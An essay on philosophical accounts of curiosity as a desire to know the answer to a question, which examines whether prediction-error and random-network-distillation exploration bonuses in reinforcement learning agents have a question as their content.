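# Curiosity as a desire to know the answer to a question, and whether exploration bonuses in machines have it

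## Questions, curiosity and exploration bonuses: the basic ideas

A curious person wonders about something, such as who won last night's game or why dogs bark, and wants to find out. Several philosophers hold that curiosity always concerns a question, and that a person ought not to be curious about that question once she knows the answer. Computer scientists often call a learning program curious when it earns extra reward for encountering things it predicted badly, or for making observations that reduce its uncertainty.

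### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and its German translation are two sentences, but they express one proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* gives a working definition of propositions as the things that different people can believe or doubt in common, and the things that are true or false in the first instance.

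A propositional attitude is a state of mind that involves some stance towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes such attitudes by naming a person, an attitude and a that-clause, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Someone else might fear or disbelieve the same proposition, which philosophers call the content of the attitude.

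Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a creature to have a state with content, and the disagreement matters for machines. Representationalists say a believer must have some internal item that stands for the proposition and plays the right part in thought and action. On Fred Dretske's version, an organism represents that something is so if it has a part whose function is to be in a certain state only when that thing is so. Some marine bacteria carry tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and lead them down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them, so on Dretske's view even they represent the direction of safer water. He did not think they had beliefs, because they lack a connected set of such systems and cannot learn by association. Dispositionalists attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour. If a visitor from space did taxes and followed football as any human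 would, they would say he had beliefs about both, whatever was in his head. The two tests can give different results for a learning program, since it may behave like a curious animal while its programmers can see exactly what is inside it.

### Questions as sets of answers

Interrogative sentences have contents too. "Who won?" expresses a question, which is distinct from both the English words and the act of asking somebody. A question is neither true nor false, so it seems not to be a proposition.

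The standard way to model a question goes back to the logician Charles Hamblin, who in 1973 described a question as setting up a choice among the propositions that count as its answers. The simplest version identifies the question with the set of those propositions, false ones included. Theorists differ over which propositions belong in the set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* explains. Suppose Paul and Nina are the only people who might come to dinner, and the question is who is coming. Hamblin's set contains "Paul is coming" and "Nina is coming", which could both be true. In 1984, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof used exhaustive answers instead: both are coming, only Paul is, only Nina is, or nobody is. Exactly one of these four must be true, so they form what logicians call a partition of the possibilities. Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory has the clearer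 test for what counts as an answer, but it runs into trouble with conditional questions such as "If Ann comes, will Bill come too?" For a yes-or-no question, the two theories give the same set.

A complete answer settles a question, while a partial answer only narrows it down. In *Norms of Inquiry*, the philosopher Haziza uses the question "Where are my keys?" as an example. "The keys are in the drawer" is a complete answer, and "the keys are either in the drawer or in the backpack" is a partial one because it rules out the kitchen counter. He also calls an answer partial if it rules nothing out but favours one complete answer over another. Evidence from repeated trials is very often of this weaker kind.

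Questions also have presuppositions. Someone who asks who won a game assumes that somebody did, and the reply "they called the game off" corrects that assumption instead of answering the question. The truth may therefore lie outside a question's set of answers, in which case narrowing down the set won't find it.

### Knowing who won, and wondering who won

In English, the verb "know" can take a question as well as a that-clause. Ann can know that Bob won, and she can know who won. On the usual understanding, she knows who won by knowing a proposition that answers the question, in this case that Bob won. How much she must know depends on the question. Haziza (2022) points out in *Curious to Know* that Ann needs to know of only a shop or two to know where one can buy an Italian newspaper, but on one reading she must know of each person whether he or she came to the party to know who came. He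 avoids the phrase "know the answer" because "the" suggests a single answer, and questions like the newspaper one have several good answers.

The verb "know" can take a question or a proposition, as in "Ann knows who won" and "Ann knows that Bob won". "Wonder" in the relevant sense takes only a question, since "Ann wonders that Bob won" reports a different kind of state. Wondering and being curious are therefore the usual examples of interrogative attitudes, which are states whose object is a question. Accounts of curiosity disagree about the role of the question. On the desire-to-know account, which Haziza defends, being curious who won is wanting, for its own sake, to come to know who won. On the question-content account, the content of curiosity is the question itself rather than a proposition about one's own knowledge. On the motoric account, curiosity drives investigative behaviour directly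 and needs no question as content.

Inquiry requires both an interrogative attitude, such as curiosity, and an action that stems from it. In Haziza's examples, someone who is curious whether there is beer in the fridge is not inquiring until they look or ask somebody, and someone who opens the fridge to exercise their arm is not inquiring into what is inside. Because the same movement can be an inquiry or exercise depending on the attitude behind it, the fact that a program keeps opening doors is not enough to show that it is inquiring into anything.

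A norm on an attitude is a standard for when one ought, or ought not, to have it. People can break such norms. Many philosophers think, for instance, that one should assert only what one knows, but liars still make assertions. The ignorance norm says that one ought not to be curious about, or inquire into, a question whose answer one knows. The argument for it is that a person who inquires treats the question as open, while a person who knows the answer treats it as closed. The norm has critics, but they and its defenders could both accept that it applies only to things that have the attitude. A thermostat that takes the temperature every minute in a room that never changes is wasting electricity, but it isn't wondering about anything, so it can't break the norm.

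### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for getting a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of good decisions. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a general scheme in which the agent keeps an internal state, which in simple cases is just its current situation. The agent uses a rule called the policy to choose an action based on that state. The environment responds with a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the cycle repeats. The agent also receives numerical rewards, and its goal is to find a policy that maximizes their expected sum.

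Most agents of this kind also learn a value estimate, a forecast of the reward that will follow from a given state or action. For example, a junction in a maze may bring no reward itself but still warrant a high value estimate because the exit is nearby. When a forecast turns out too low or too high, the learning algorithm shifts it towards what happened, and the policy comes to favour actions with higher estimates. None of this requires the agent to predict what it will see next, though some agents have a separate component, a model of the environment, for making such predictions.

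The scheme works well when rewards come often. But suppose a maze has twenty junctions in a row, each with two paths, where a wrong turn ends the attempt and only reaching the exit earns a reward. An agent that turns at random gets through about once in a million tries. Until it first succeeds, it collects no reward, so its value estimates all stay at zero and it learns nothing. According to *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025), random exploration, such as usually taking the action that looks best and occasionally an arbitrary one, is effective when rewards are frequent and helpful but often struggles elsewhere. Real tasks are often closer to the maze. For example, a robot might be rewarded for opening a door but not for reaching towards the handle.

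Engineers' usual remedy is an exploration bonus, also called intrinsic reward, which is extra reward that the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar or informative situations. *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (2021) gives the common arrangement, in which the agent multiplies the bonus by a weight the designer picks and adds the result to the task reward. If a step in the maze earns no task reward and a bonus of 0.5, and the weight is 0.1, the agent learns as if the step had earned a reward of 0.05. Because value estimates predict the total future reward, including bonuses, the agent will also learn to cross unrewarding familiar rooms to reach a place where bonuses are high.

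Two kinds of bonus matter most for the comparison with curiosity. A prediction-error bonus equals the error in the agent's prediction of its next observation. An information-gain bonus equals how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about something its designer has specified, such as the rules of its environment.

### The two-button box

A small environment is enough to distinguish these ideas. A box has two buttons and a lamp. Button A always lights the lamp green. Button B lights it green or red at random, with equal probability. The user, a person or a learning agent, does not know this at the start and can find out only by pressing the buttons.

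Someone about to press a button can ask which colour this press will give (the outcome question) or how often the button gives green (the rule question). The outcome question has two possible answers, green and red, and the press gives the complete answer. The possible answers to the rule question are all the proportions from never to always, and no single press gives a complete answer. A red light from button B gives a partial answer, because it rules out "always green". If the next press gives green, that rules out "never green". After that, no further press can rule out a proportion, but it can make some more likely than others.

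Someone who knows that A always gives green knows the outcome of every future press of A, but someone who knows that B gives green half the time knows B's whole rule and still doesn't know the next colour. Each press of B also raises a new question about its outcome. Seeing that the seventh press gave red answers the question about that press, but the question about the eighth is as open as the one about the seventh was.

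It is not always clear when someone knows a rule. Suppose the user has learned that a button either always gives a green light or does so half the time. One red light shows that it is a half-green button. Ten greens in a row do not prove that it always gives green, because a half-green button would produce that run once in 1,024 tries. Most people would say by then that they knew the button always gives green, and an agent that tracks probabilities would be nearly certain but never fully certain. "Once the answer is known" therefore refers to a definite moment for some rule questions but is a matter of degree for others.

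Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse a more elaborate version of button B. Their machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose permanently between two modes. In one, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. In the other, it never gets that early answer, but the display stays on, and pressing its buttons produces partly random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. They prove that if the reward is the agent's surprise at each observation, the policies that earn the most reward are exactly those that choose the display over the early answer, however heavily later rewards are discounted. The display gives the agent an endless supply of outcome questions, but the rule question was answered before it began. They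 note that the result concerns which policies score highest, not how an agent would do in training. Still, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that in practice, bonuses based on prediction error may keep rewarding visits to states the agent already understands well when the environment is noisy.

A person who kept pressing B to find out how often it gives green, long after finding out, would seem to clearly violate the ignorance norm. An agent that keeps pressing B for its bonus behaves in much the same way. To show that the agent also violates the norm, one has to show that some part of it, perhaps its predictor, its bonus or its value estimates, has a question as its content, and say whether that is the outcome question or the rule question. One then has to show that a bonus that continues after the agent knows the answer violates the norm,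 and is not just a poor use of button presses.

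## Three accounts of what curiosity is directed at

Deciding whether a learning program has a question as its content first requires an account of how a question enters a curious person's state of mind. The choice between the desire-to-know, question-content and motoric accounts matters for machines because a program might represent a question without representing its own knowledge, or represent neither and still have an urge to investigate.

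### Curiosity as a kind of desire

Haziza divides the desire-to-know account into the claim that curiosity is a desire and the claim that only knowledge satisfies it. One could accept either claim without the other.

Haziza argues that curiosity is a desire because the two have so much in common. Both move people to act, and both vary in strength. Both usually begin when someone notices that they lack something, such as chocolate or an answer, and getting it feels good and satisfies the desire or the curiosity. Haziza can't think of any other state with all these features. Anger shares several, but he says that nothing can satisfy or frustrate it. That seems doubtful, since an apology satisfies resentment in roughly the way an answer satisfies curiosity. His evidence from language is stronger. It sounds contradictory to say that someone is curious why dogs bark but has no desire to know.

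The claim that curiosity is directed at knowledge rests partly on lottery cases. Suppose a woman infers from the enormous odds against her ticket that it lost, and she is right. She has excellent reason for her belief, yet she can sensibly say that she doesn't know whether she won and is still curious. So true belief, even with good reasons, doesn't seem to be enough to satisfy curiosity. Knowledge does seem to be enough, since "I know who won, but I'm curious who won" sounds wrong. Philosophers also use the oddness of such sentences as evidence for the ignorance norm.

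The simple account of curiosity as a desire to know has counterexamples. Someone who is about to run out of medicine wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open, but she may not be at all curious about it. An employee whose boss has sent him to count the stairs in a building wants to know how many there are, but he may not be curious either. Haziza therefore refines the account to require that the person want the knowledge for its own sake, though she may also want it for some further purpose.

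People can also want what they already have. Someone who likes her job wants to have it, and she may likewise want to know the things she already knows, in the sense that she would hate to lose that knowledge, but she isn't curious about them. Haziza answers that curiosity is a desire to go from not knowing to knowing.

In the hardest case, from the philosopher Jane Friedman, someone shows you a box and tells you that finding out what is inside will kill you instantly. You may be very curious about the contents, yet you would say you don't want to know. Haziza replies that people who say "I don't want to" are often reporting the balance of their desires. A dieter who says she doesn't want chocolate may want it a lot but want to avoid the calories more. On this view, curiosity need only be one desire among others, which may outweigh it, so someone can be curious and do nothing about it.

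With these changes, being curious who won means wanting to come to know who won for its own sake, even if other desires outweigh this one.

### Ann and the painting

Haziza also draws on the phrase "curious to do something", which he thinks other philosophers had ignored. English speakers say they are curious to see a friend's new flat or to meet the neighbours. "I'm curious to go to sleep" is puzzling, but it makes sense if the speaker has a strange and memorable experience every time she sleeps. Haziza proposes that a person is curious to do something when she wants to do it as a way of coming to know something.

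In his main example, Bob has made a new painting and Ann is curious to see it. She sees it, and her curiosity ends because she now knows what it looks like. A few days later she wants to see it again because she enjoyed it, but she isn't curious to see it. If she then learned that it alludes to a famous older work, she might become curious to see it again, since there would be something new to find out.

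Ann's visits might look exactly alike to an observer. They differ in whether she expects the visit to tell her something she wants to know. A learning agent that keeps returning to some sight because it gets a reward there could resemble Ann on either visit, and an observer couldn't tell which from its route.

"Curious to know who won" seems to mean the same as "curious who won", whereas "curious to guess who won" sounds wrong, even though one can want to guess. Haziza takes this to show that curiosity aims at knowledge and not at some weaker state such as an opinion. The evidence comes from English, with some support from French and Hebrew, so it bears most directly on what people mean when they call someone curious. An animal or a machine could have a closely related state for which no language has a convenient phrase.

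### The question as the whole content

If curiosity is a desire to know who won, its content is a proposition, roughly "that I come to know who won". That proposition involves the curious person and their knowledge as well as the question. On the question-content account, the content of curiosity is only the question "who won?"

All sides agree that curiosity involves a question in some way, but the grammar of verbs like "wonder" can't settle whether the question is the whole content of curiosity or a part of it. "Wonder" takes a "who" or "whether" clause, and one might guess that any verb that does so reports an attitude towards a question. But *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* points out that "know" takes such clauses too, and knowing whether it will rain is not a questioning state. "Want to know" also takes them, and Haziza can say that it reports an ordinary desire whose content is a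 proposition.

Whitcomb (2010) gives a better argument from language in *Curiosity was framed*. People express beliefs by asserting things, and what they assert is the content of the belief. They express curiosity by asking questions, so by analogy the content of curiosity should be a question. The analogy is suggestive, but someone who wants salt may ask "Is there any salt?", and that doesn't make a question the content of their desire.

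His main argument concerns creatures that lack the concept of knowledge. Whitcomb thinks a small child or an animal could be curious without any concept of the state that would satisfy its curiosity, whether that state is knowledge, true belief or justified belief. He therefore rejects the reply that a creature without the concept of knowledge could still desire knowledge under some other description, just as Aristotle, when thirsty, wanted H2O under the concept of water without having the concept of H2O.

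This leaves Whitcomb with three claims that can't all be true: curiosity is a desire, the content of a desire always includes some concept of what would satisfy it, and a creature can be curious without any such concept. He gives up the second. In his view, a curious creature needs concepts only of the things its question is about. A dog that is curious about where the ball went needs some way to think of the ball and of places, but not of knowing.

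In Whitcomb's theory, knowledge is still the only thing that satisfies curiosity. He compares curiosity to hunger, which is a desire for nourishment. A pill that merely made people feel well fed would not satisfy their hunger. Likewise, someone who is wrongly convinced that she has found the answer only seems to have satisfied her curiosity.

Haziza objects to Whitcomb's account, which combines a desire with a question as its content. Suppose Ann wants both to know and to see what Bob is doing. These are different desires, since a phone call could satisfy the first but not the second. If the content of both is the question "what is Bob doing?", then two different desires have the same content. If only the desire to know has a question as its content, Whitcomb needs a reason for treating "know" differently from "see".

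The objection depends on the assumption that desires with the same content are the same desire. Whitcomb could deny this, because he already separates the content of curiosity from what satisfies it. Two desires could then have the same question as their content, but one would be satisfied by knowing and the other by seeing. But this would make curiosity unlike most desires, whose content states what would satisfy them. For example, the content of a desire to dance is that one dances, and dancing would satisfy it.

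Friedman and Peter Carruthers avoid the objection because they don't class curiosity as a desire. According to Haziza, they treat it as a basic attitude of its own kind, which takes questions as its contents as belief takes propositions. This makes it harder for them to explain why being curious to see a painting seems to be a way of wanting to see it.

### The argument from metacognition

Philosophers who accept the question-content account rely mainly on an argument about animals. They argue that a desire to know is a desire about one's own state of mind, so a creature with such a desire must be able to represent its own knowledge. They conclude that curiosity isn't a desire to know, because many animals are curious but probably can't represent their own knowledge.

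There is good evidence that animals investigate things for reasons other than food. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes an old experiment in which rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours were returned to cages with fresh bedding and explored it before touching the food. In another study, octopuses handled plastic toys as often when they were full as when they were hungry, so it's unlikely that they mistook the toys for prey. Monkeys will give up some juice to learn the results of gambles even when they can't use the information.

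There is much less evidence that animals can think about knowledge. Researchers still dispute whether even monkeys can represent states of mind as such. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Carruthers says that those who define curiosity as a desire for knowledge must either find it hard to count cats and rats as curious or credit them with a kind of self-awareness for which there is no evidence. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, similarly think that when animals search for information in experiments, a simpler motive that directs questions at their surroundings explains the searching better than reflection on their own minds.

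Haziza replies that the argument uses a double standard. People say that cats are curious, but they also say that a cat wants to look out of the window, and looking is as much a state of the cat as knowing is. As evidence that animals are curious, Carruthers describes how they approach, sniff and walk round an unfamiliar object. If a person did the same, we would say that she was curious and that she wanted to know what the thing was. The behaviour supports both descriptions equally, so one can't use it to credit animals with curiosity and deny them the desire to know.

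He then argues that animals do have what a desire to know requires. Carruthers accepts that curious animals can somehow detect their own ignorance and respond to it. Otherwise a cat in a new house couldn't explore while it was ignorant and stop once it knew its way around. Haziza proposes that if an agent can consistently detect whether a condition holds, and when it doesn't hold acts in ways that reliably bring it about, then the agent can have mental states with that condition as their content, even without a concept of the condition. Animals do this with their own knowledge, so they can want to know.

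This proposal would make it fairly easy for a machine to want to know, and perhaps too easy. A thermostat detects whether the room is warm and reliably warms it when it is cold. Haziza could say that a thermostat is not an agent, but then he needs to explain what makes something an agent, and his account would rest mostly on that explanation. The disagreement is much like the one between dispositionalists and representationalists about belief, since Haziza asks what the creature can detect and do, while his opponents ask what its mind contains. A program that tracked its own uncertainty and reliably acted to reduce it would go a long way towards wanting to know by Haziza's standard, but his opponents would also require some internal item that stood for knowing.

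Nagel defends the desire-to-know account on different grounds. She thinks curious animals find surprise rewarding, and that because animals learn when events violate their expectations, an appetite for surprise amounts to a desire to gain knowledge. An animal can feel surprise without reflecting on its own mind. Her argument depends on the link between surprise and learning, so it would not automatically apply to a machine in which surprise did not reliably lead to learning.

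### How a brain might hold a question

The question-content account would be more convincing if it explained what it is for an animal to have a question in mind. Carruthers has suggested an explanation, which a later paper, *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, illustrates with an imagined chimpanzee. The illustration uses a common type of model of how brains recognise things, in which groups of neurons represent different possibilities. Each group becomes more active as evidence for its possibility comes in, and it suppresses the others. The first group to reach a threshold determines what the brain recognises.

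A female chimpanzee hears the dominant male threaten an adolescent. One group of her neurons represents the dominant male winning, and another represents the adolescent winning. Because of her past experience, the first group reaches the threshold for a prediction almost at once, and she pays no more attention. Later she hears the second-ranking male threaten the dominant one. The groups representing each male winning now both have strong support and inhibit each other, so neither reaches the threshold. The result matters to her, and she forms an attitude whose content is "who will win?", which makes her look up and watch.

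In this account her ignorance causes the curiosity, but nothing in her brain has to stand for ignorance. Carruthers later changed this because people often become curious almost immediately. If curiosity began only when every other group had failed to reach the threshold, it would have to wait for some time limit to pass. He now proposes a separate group of neurons that signals ignorance and competes with the others. The signal carries information about what the animal doesn't know, but the animal can have it without any idea of itself as ignorant.

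### An urge to investigate, without a question

The motoric account includes this signal but does not treat curiosity as directed at a question. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, published in *Mind & Language*, proposes that curiosity directly motivates investigative behaviour, some of it innate and some learned.

One reason for dropping questions from an account of curiosity is that even a simple question requires general ideas. An insect can represent a particular direction or place, but the general idea of "where" is more demanding. The better-known difficulty is that curiosity fades gradually, while a question seems to be either answered or not. If you ask "What is near here?" and hear that there is a church a block away, your question has been answered. If a young rat in a new maze had that question, learning about one corridor would answer it and the rat would stop exploring. Real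 rats keep exploring, and their interest declines as they get to know the place.

The paper considers the reply that what someone means by a question can be narrower than the words, so answers to what they mean can come in degrees. If two friends have just agreed to go for lunch, naming the church doesn't answer "What is near here?", and naming one café answers it less fully than naming them all. But on this reply, the rat's question would have to be something like "What are the main landmarks here, in enough detail for finding my way later?", and the paper finds it unlikely that rats, let alone bees, have anything so complicated in mind.

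This difficulty is less serious if a question is a set of possible answers. The rat's question could be which of many possible layouts the maze has. Each corridor it explores partly answers the question by ruling out some layouts, and its curiosity can fade as fewer possibilities remain. Even a simple question, such as "How often does button B give green?", is answered only gradually, through repeated presses. The remaining objection is that rats may have no explicit symbol for such a question. But rats do build maps of their surroundings, and a map with gaps might be enough to distinguish the possibilities.

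Another objection to the question-content account concerns how people choose. Someone may be curious what a bear will do and also afraid of it, and has to weigh the curiosity against the fear. Many psychologists think people do this by comparing how good or bad the options seem. Fear makes the bear's approach seem bad, but it isn't clear what it would mean for the question "what will the bear do?" to seem good. The person could weigh how rewarding it would be to learn the answer, but that requires thinking about their own learning, which the account was supposed to avoid.

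On the motoric account, the action itself seems good to the creature. A signal of ignorance automatically sets off urges to attend, approach, sniff or handle. The brain predicts what these actions would be like and assigns them a value, partly innate and partly learned from past rewards. It can compare this value with the value of running away. If the creature investigates, learning is rewarding. Learning also weakens the signal of ignorance, which weakens the urge and makes the actions seem less attractive. Each stage can come in degrees.

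Most of the evidence for this account shows that its parts exist. In one experiment that *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* cites, people moved a figure on a screen up or down depending on whether a word was a noun or an adjective. They were quicker when the rule sent the figure towards a pleasant word or away from an unpleasant one, although pleasantness had nothing to do with the task. This suggests that seeing something as good triggers an impulse to get closer to it, but it doesn't show that curiosity consists of such impulses.

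People also ask questions out loud, which seems to count against the account. According to the paper, asking is one more investigative action that children learn because it pays off. A parent reading a story says "What will little bear do?" and turns the page, which satisfies the child's curiosity. The child learns that words like these come before a rewarding discovery, and starts to use them. If that is right, asking "who won?" doesn't show that the speaker already had a question as the content of her curiosity, and Whitcomb's argument from asking loses its force.

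A critic might say that the rat's exploring still contains an implicit question, such as "What is around here?" The paper replies that this adds nothing to the explanation, because the signal of ignorance, the urge and the reward already account for what the rat does.

However, the signal of ignorance has to be about something specific, or the chimpanzee would be as likely to sniff a leaf as to watch the fight. The paper describes the signal as competing with groups of neurons that represent the things that might happen, and those groups look a lot like a set of possible answers. On the motoric account, they belong to the process that starts curiosity, while the content of curiosity itself consists of the anticipated actions and their likely results. Whether the chimpanzee has a question then depends largely on whether that process counts as part of her curiosity.

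This is also the account that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent comes closest to satisfying. The agent chooses by comparing the values of actions, and an exploration bonus raises the value of actions that lead to the bonus. But if that were enough for curiosity, the agent's curiosity would have no question as its content, and it would be hard to say what the ignorance norm required of it.

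### Three tests for question content

The three tests below for whether a machine has a question as its content are a synthesis of these philosophers' accounts. None of the philosophers offers such a test. The tests don't require the machine to have an explicit symbol for a question or a concept of knowledge.

A state passes the answer-set test if it distinguishes a set of possible answers. Drucker (2022), in *Wondering on and with Purpose*, describes wondering as an activity of considering propositions that might, as far as the wonderer can tell, answer the question. The chimpanzee's state passes if it includes the competing groups of neurons, because they separate one male's victory from the other's. But passing can't require a full list of answers. Friedman has argued that a person might wonder about something without being able to think of a single possible answer. *Wondering and Epistemic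 Desires* suggests that understanding a question means knowing, at least in part, what would count as answering it. A poker player who wonders which card her opponent drew knows that "the ace of spades" would answer her question and that "the ace of spades or the queen of hearts" would only narrow it down. So it is enough for the state to respond differently to an answer, a partial answer and an irrelevant fact.

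A state passes the stopping test if it ends because the subject has acquired one of those answers. The accounts largely agree that learning ends curiosity, though Haziza and Whitcomb say that it takes knowledge, while Carruthers has allowed that coming to believe an answer is enough. A child pressing the buttons on the two-button box may stop because lunch is ready, and her stopping is then not evidence either way about whether she had a question. One can test for the cause by supplying the answer in another way. If a friend had shown Ann a good photograph of Bob's painting, she might have lost her curiosity without a visit, but her later wish to enjoy the painting again would have survived. When the answer comes gradually, the state can fade gradually and still pass the test, as long as the fading follows the evidence.

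A state can pass the stopping test even if getting the answer doesn't always end it. If having a question as content made it impossible to stay curious after learning the answer, nobody could break the ignorance norm. The test therefore requires only that getting the answer normally ends the state. If the state continues, that needs an explanation, such as the person not noticing that they know the answer.

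The guidance test is whether the state steers action towards those answers rather than towards just any information. Someone who is curious how often button B gives green will press B, because the information she would get from pressing A wouldn't answer her question. This is the point of Haziza's analysis, on which someone who is curious to do something wants to do it because of what it would tell her. On the motoric account, too, which urges a creature has depends on the nature of its ignorance. The state can still tend to steer action when other desires outweigh it, as in the case of the deadly box.

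Dover (2023), in *Two kinds of curiosity*, argues that accounts based on questions and knowledge of their answers leave out what Dover calls erotic curiosity. If so, a creature could fail all three tests and still be curious in that way.

A state could also pass all three tests without being curiosity. A program might find a name in an alphabetical list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. It keeps track of the possible positions, it stops because it has found the right one, and it looks where it will rule out the most, so it passes. Yet hardly anyone would call it curious. On Haziza's account it lacks a desire to know for its own sake, and on the motoric account it lacks any urge that makes looking seem attractive. An exploration bonus gives an agent something closer to that urge, since it makes certain observations rewarding in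 themselves. The tests are then needed to establish whether the reward is tied to a question.

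## Prediction-error bonuses and the question they might ask

A prediction is a guess at the answer to a question, so a program rewarded for its prediction errors is an obvious place to look for such a question. Two methods, from 2017 and 2018, set the pattern for these bonuses, and researchers still use both.

### Paying an agent for its mistakes

The simplest prediction-error bonus rewards an agent for its errors in predicting its next view of the world, pixel by pixel. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that an agent watching leaves move in a breeze can't predict where each leaf will go, so it would keep getting a bonus for watching them, even though the leaves make no difference to it. They want the bonus to depend only on things the agent controls and things that could affect it, such as a car somebody else is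 driving.

Their agent therefore predicts a summary of each view. One neural network, the encoder, turns the screen into a list of 288 numbers. To teach the encoder what to keep, they add a network that receives the encodings of two successive screens and has to guess which action the agent took between them. If the agent turned left, the walls will have shifted to the right, so it helps to record where the walls are. Leaves give no clue to what the agent did, so the encoder has no incentive to record them. Another network, the forward model, receives the current encoding and the chosen action and predicts the next encoding. Then the agent acts, the new screen arrives, and the program computes the bonus:

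rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here sₜ₊₁ is the new screen, φ(sₜ₊₁) is its encoding, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the encoding the forward model predicted, and η is a scaling factor the designer picks. The double bars and the small 2 mean that the program subtracts one encoding from the other, number by number, squares each difference and adds up the squares.

In the two-button box, suppose the encoding is a single number, 1 for a green light and 0 for a red one, and η is 1. If an untrained forward model predicts 0.2 for button A and the light is green, the error is 0.8 and the press earns a bonus of 0.32. After some practice the model might predict 0.9, and the bonus would be 0.005.

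Training reduces the forward model's errors and makes the policy better at collecting bonuses, along with any task reward. The policy therefore learns to find situations that the forward model predicts badly, and the forward model learns from whatever the policy finds.

This worked well in two video games. In a maze of nine rooms from the shooting game *Doom*, the only reward was for finding a vest. An agent without the bonus that started 270 steps from the vest never learned to reach it, while the agent with the bonus always did. From 350 steps away, it succeeded in 66 percent of runs. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that got no reward from the game crossed more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game.

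### "What will happen next?"

The natural candidate for this agent's question is "What will happen next?" To pass the answer-set test, some state of the agent has to distinguish possible answers, and the encoder does part of this. Two screens with the same encoding get the same bonus. If the encoder omits leaves, for example, then a leaf blowing left and a leaf blowing right count as the same answer for the purposes of the bonus. On Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory, a question divides up the possibilities, and here the encoder determines the divisions.

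They can fall in odd places. In the two-button box, only button B ever gives red, so the colour of the light helps to identify which button the agent pressed, and the encoder has a reason to record it. But suppose we replace button A with a copy of button B. Now the colour carries no information about which button the agent pressed, and the encoder has no reason to record it. A person playing with the box would still wonder whether the next light will be red or green, while for the agent those could become the same answer. (They might not, since having no reason to record something is not the same as throwing it away.)

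Pathak and colleagues tested how well their encoder ignores irrelevant input by filling 40 percent of the agent's view with white noise. The agent still learned to reach the vest every time, and a version that predicted pixels did much worse. So the encoder does exclude some differences, and which ones depends on how the designer sets it up. For example, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of exploration in artificial agents and fruit flies, includes a version of this bonus that applies the encoder to features from the agent's policy network instead of pixels. In this version, any difference that the policy network drops can't count as a difference between answers.

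The forward model distinguishes answers less than one might expect, because it produces only one guess. For button B, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, halfway between red and green. The model would make the same guess for a lamp that always glowed a colour encoded as 0.5, even though that lamp's colour would be certain. A person who wonders whether the light will be red or green treats both as possible. In this agent, the difference between red and green appears only when the program compares the guess with what happened.

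To pass the stopping test, the state has to end because the agent got an answer. Every press answers "What will this press do?", and the bonus arrives at the same moment. The bonus shrinks over time because the forward model gets better at predicting the result beforehand, which, for a button like A, amounts to learning the button's rule. So the bonus's decline fits the rule question better than the outcome question.

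Another test is to supply the answer by a different route, as the photograph of Bob's painting did. Suppose the forward model trains on a recording of someone else pressing button A a hundred times. The next time the agent presses A, it will get almost no bonus, so the bonus passes the test. But the agent's value estimate for pressing A will still be high, because it comes from earlier bonuses. The agent will keep pressing A, as if out of habit, until enough presses with little bonus have lowered the estimate.

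The guidance test shows a problem with the question "What will happen next?" The agent will learn the answer whatever it does, so the question gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. Yet the agent does prefer actions whose results the forward model has predicted badly. A better candidate is a separate question for each action, "What will happen if I do this?", with a preference for the questions the agent can't yet answer. A person who presses button B because she already knows what button A does behaves in the same way. On this reading the agent passes the test, but only loosely, because it is steered by the size of its past errors, whatever they were about.

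### Predicting a network that means nothing

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took the world out of the prediction problem. Their method uses two neural networks. One, the target, has random settings that never change, and it turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers. The other, the predictor, learns from the screens the agent has seen to produce the same list as the target. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists:

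iₜ = ‖f̂(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here f is the target network and f̂ is the predictor. Both process the screen the agent has just received. The formula contains no action, and the method makes no forecast.

This works as an exploration bonus because neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like the ones they trained on. Burda and colleagues show this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and the more examples of the other digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new pictures of that digit. A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target perfectly for every possible picture, and the bonus would then be zero everywhere, but ordinary training doesn't do that in practice.

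The method averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and open doors. The average human scored 4,753, and the same learning algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497. Even agents that got no reward from the game consistently found more than half of the rooms on the first level. In one game, the bonus jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, and most of all when it handled a torch for the first time.

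The predictor is trained to answer the question "What list of numbers does the target network give for this screen?" Formally, this question does well on the three tests. It has a definite set of possible answers, the bonus fades as the predictor learns them, and the agent seeks out the screens for which the predictor hasn't yet learned them. But the question is hardly about the world. If a pupil had to memorize an arbitrary code for every picture in a museum, her mistakes would be a good guide to which pictures she hadn't seen, but learning the codes would teach her nothing about the pictures.

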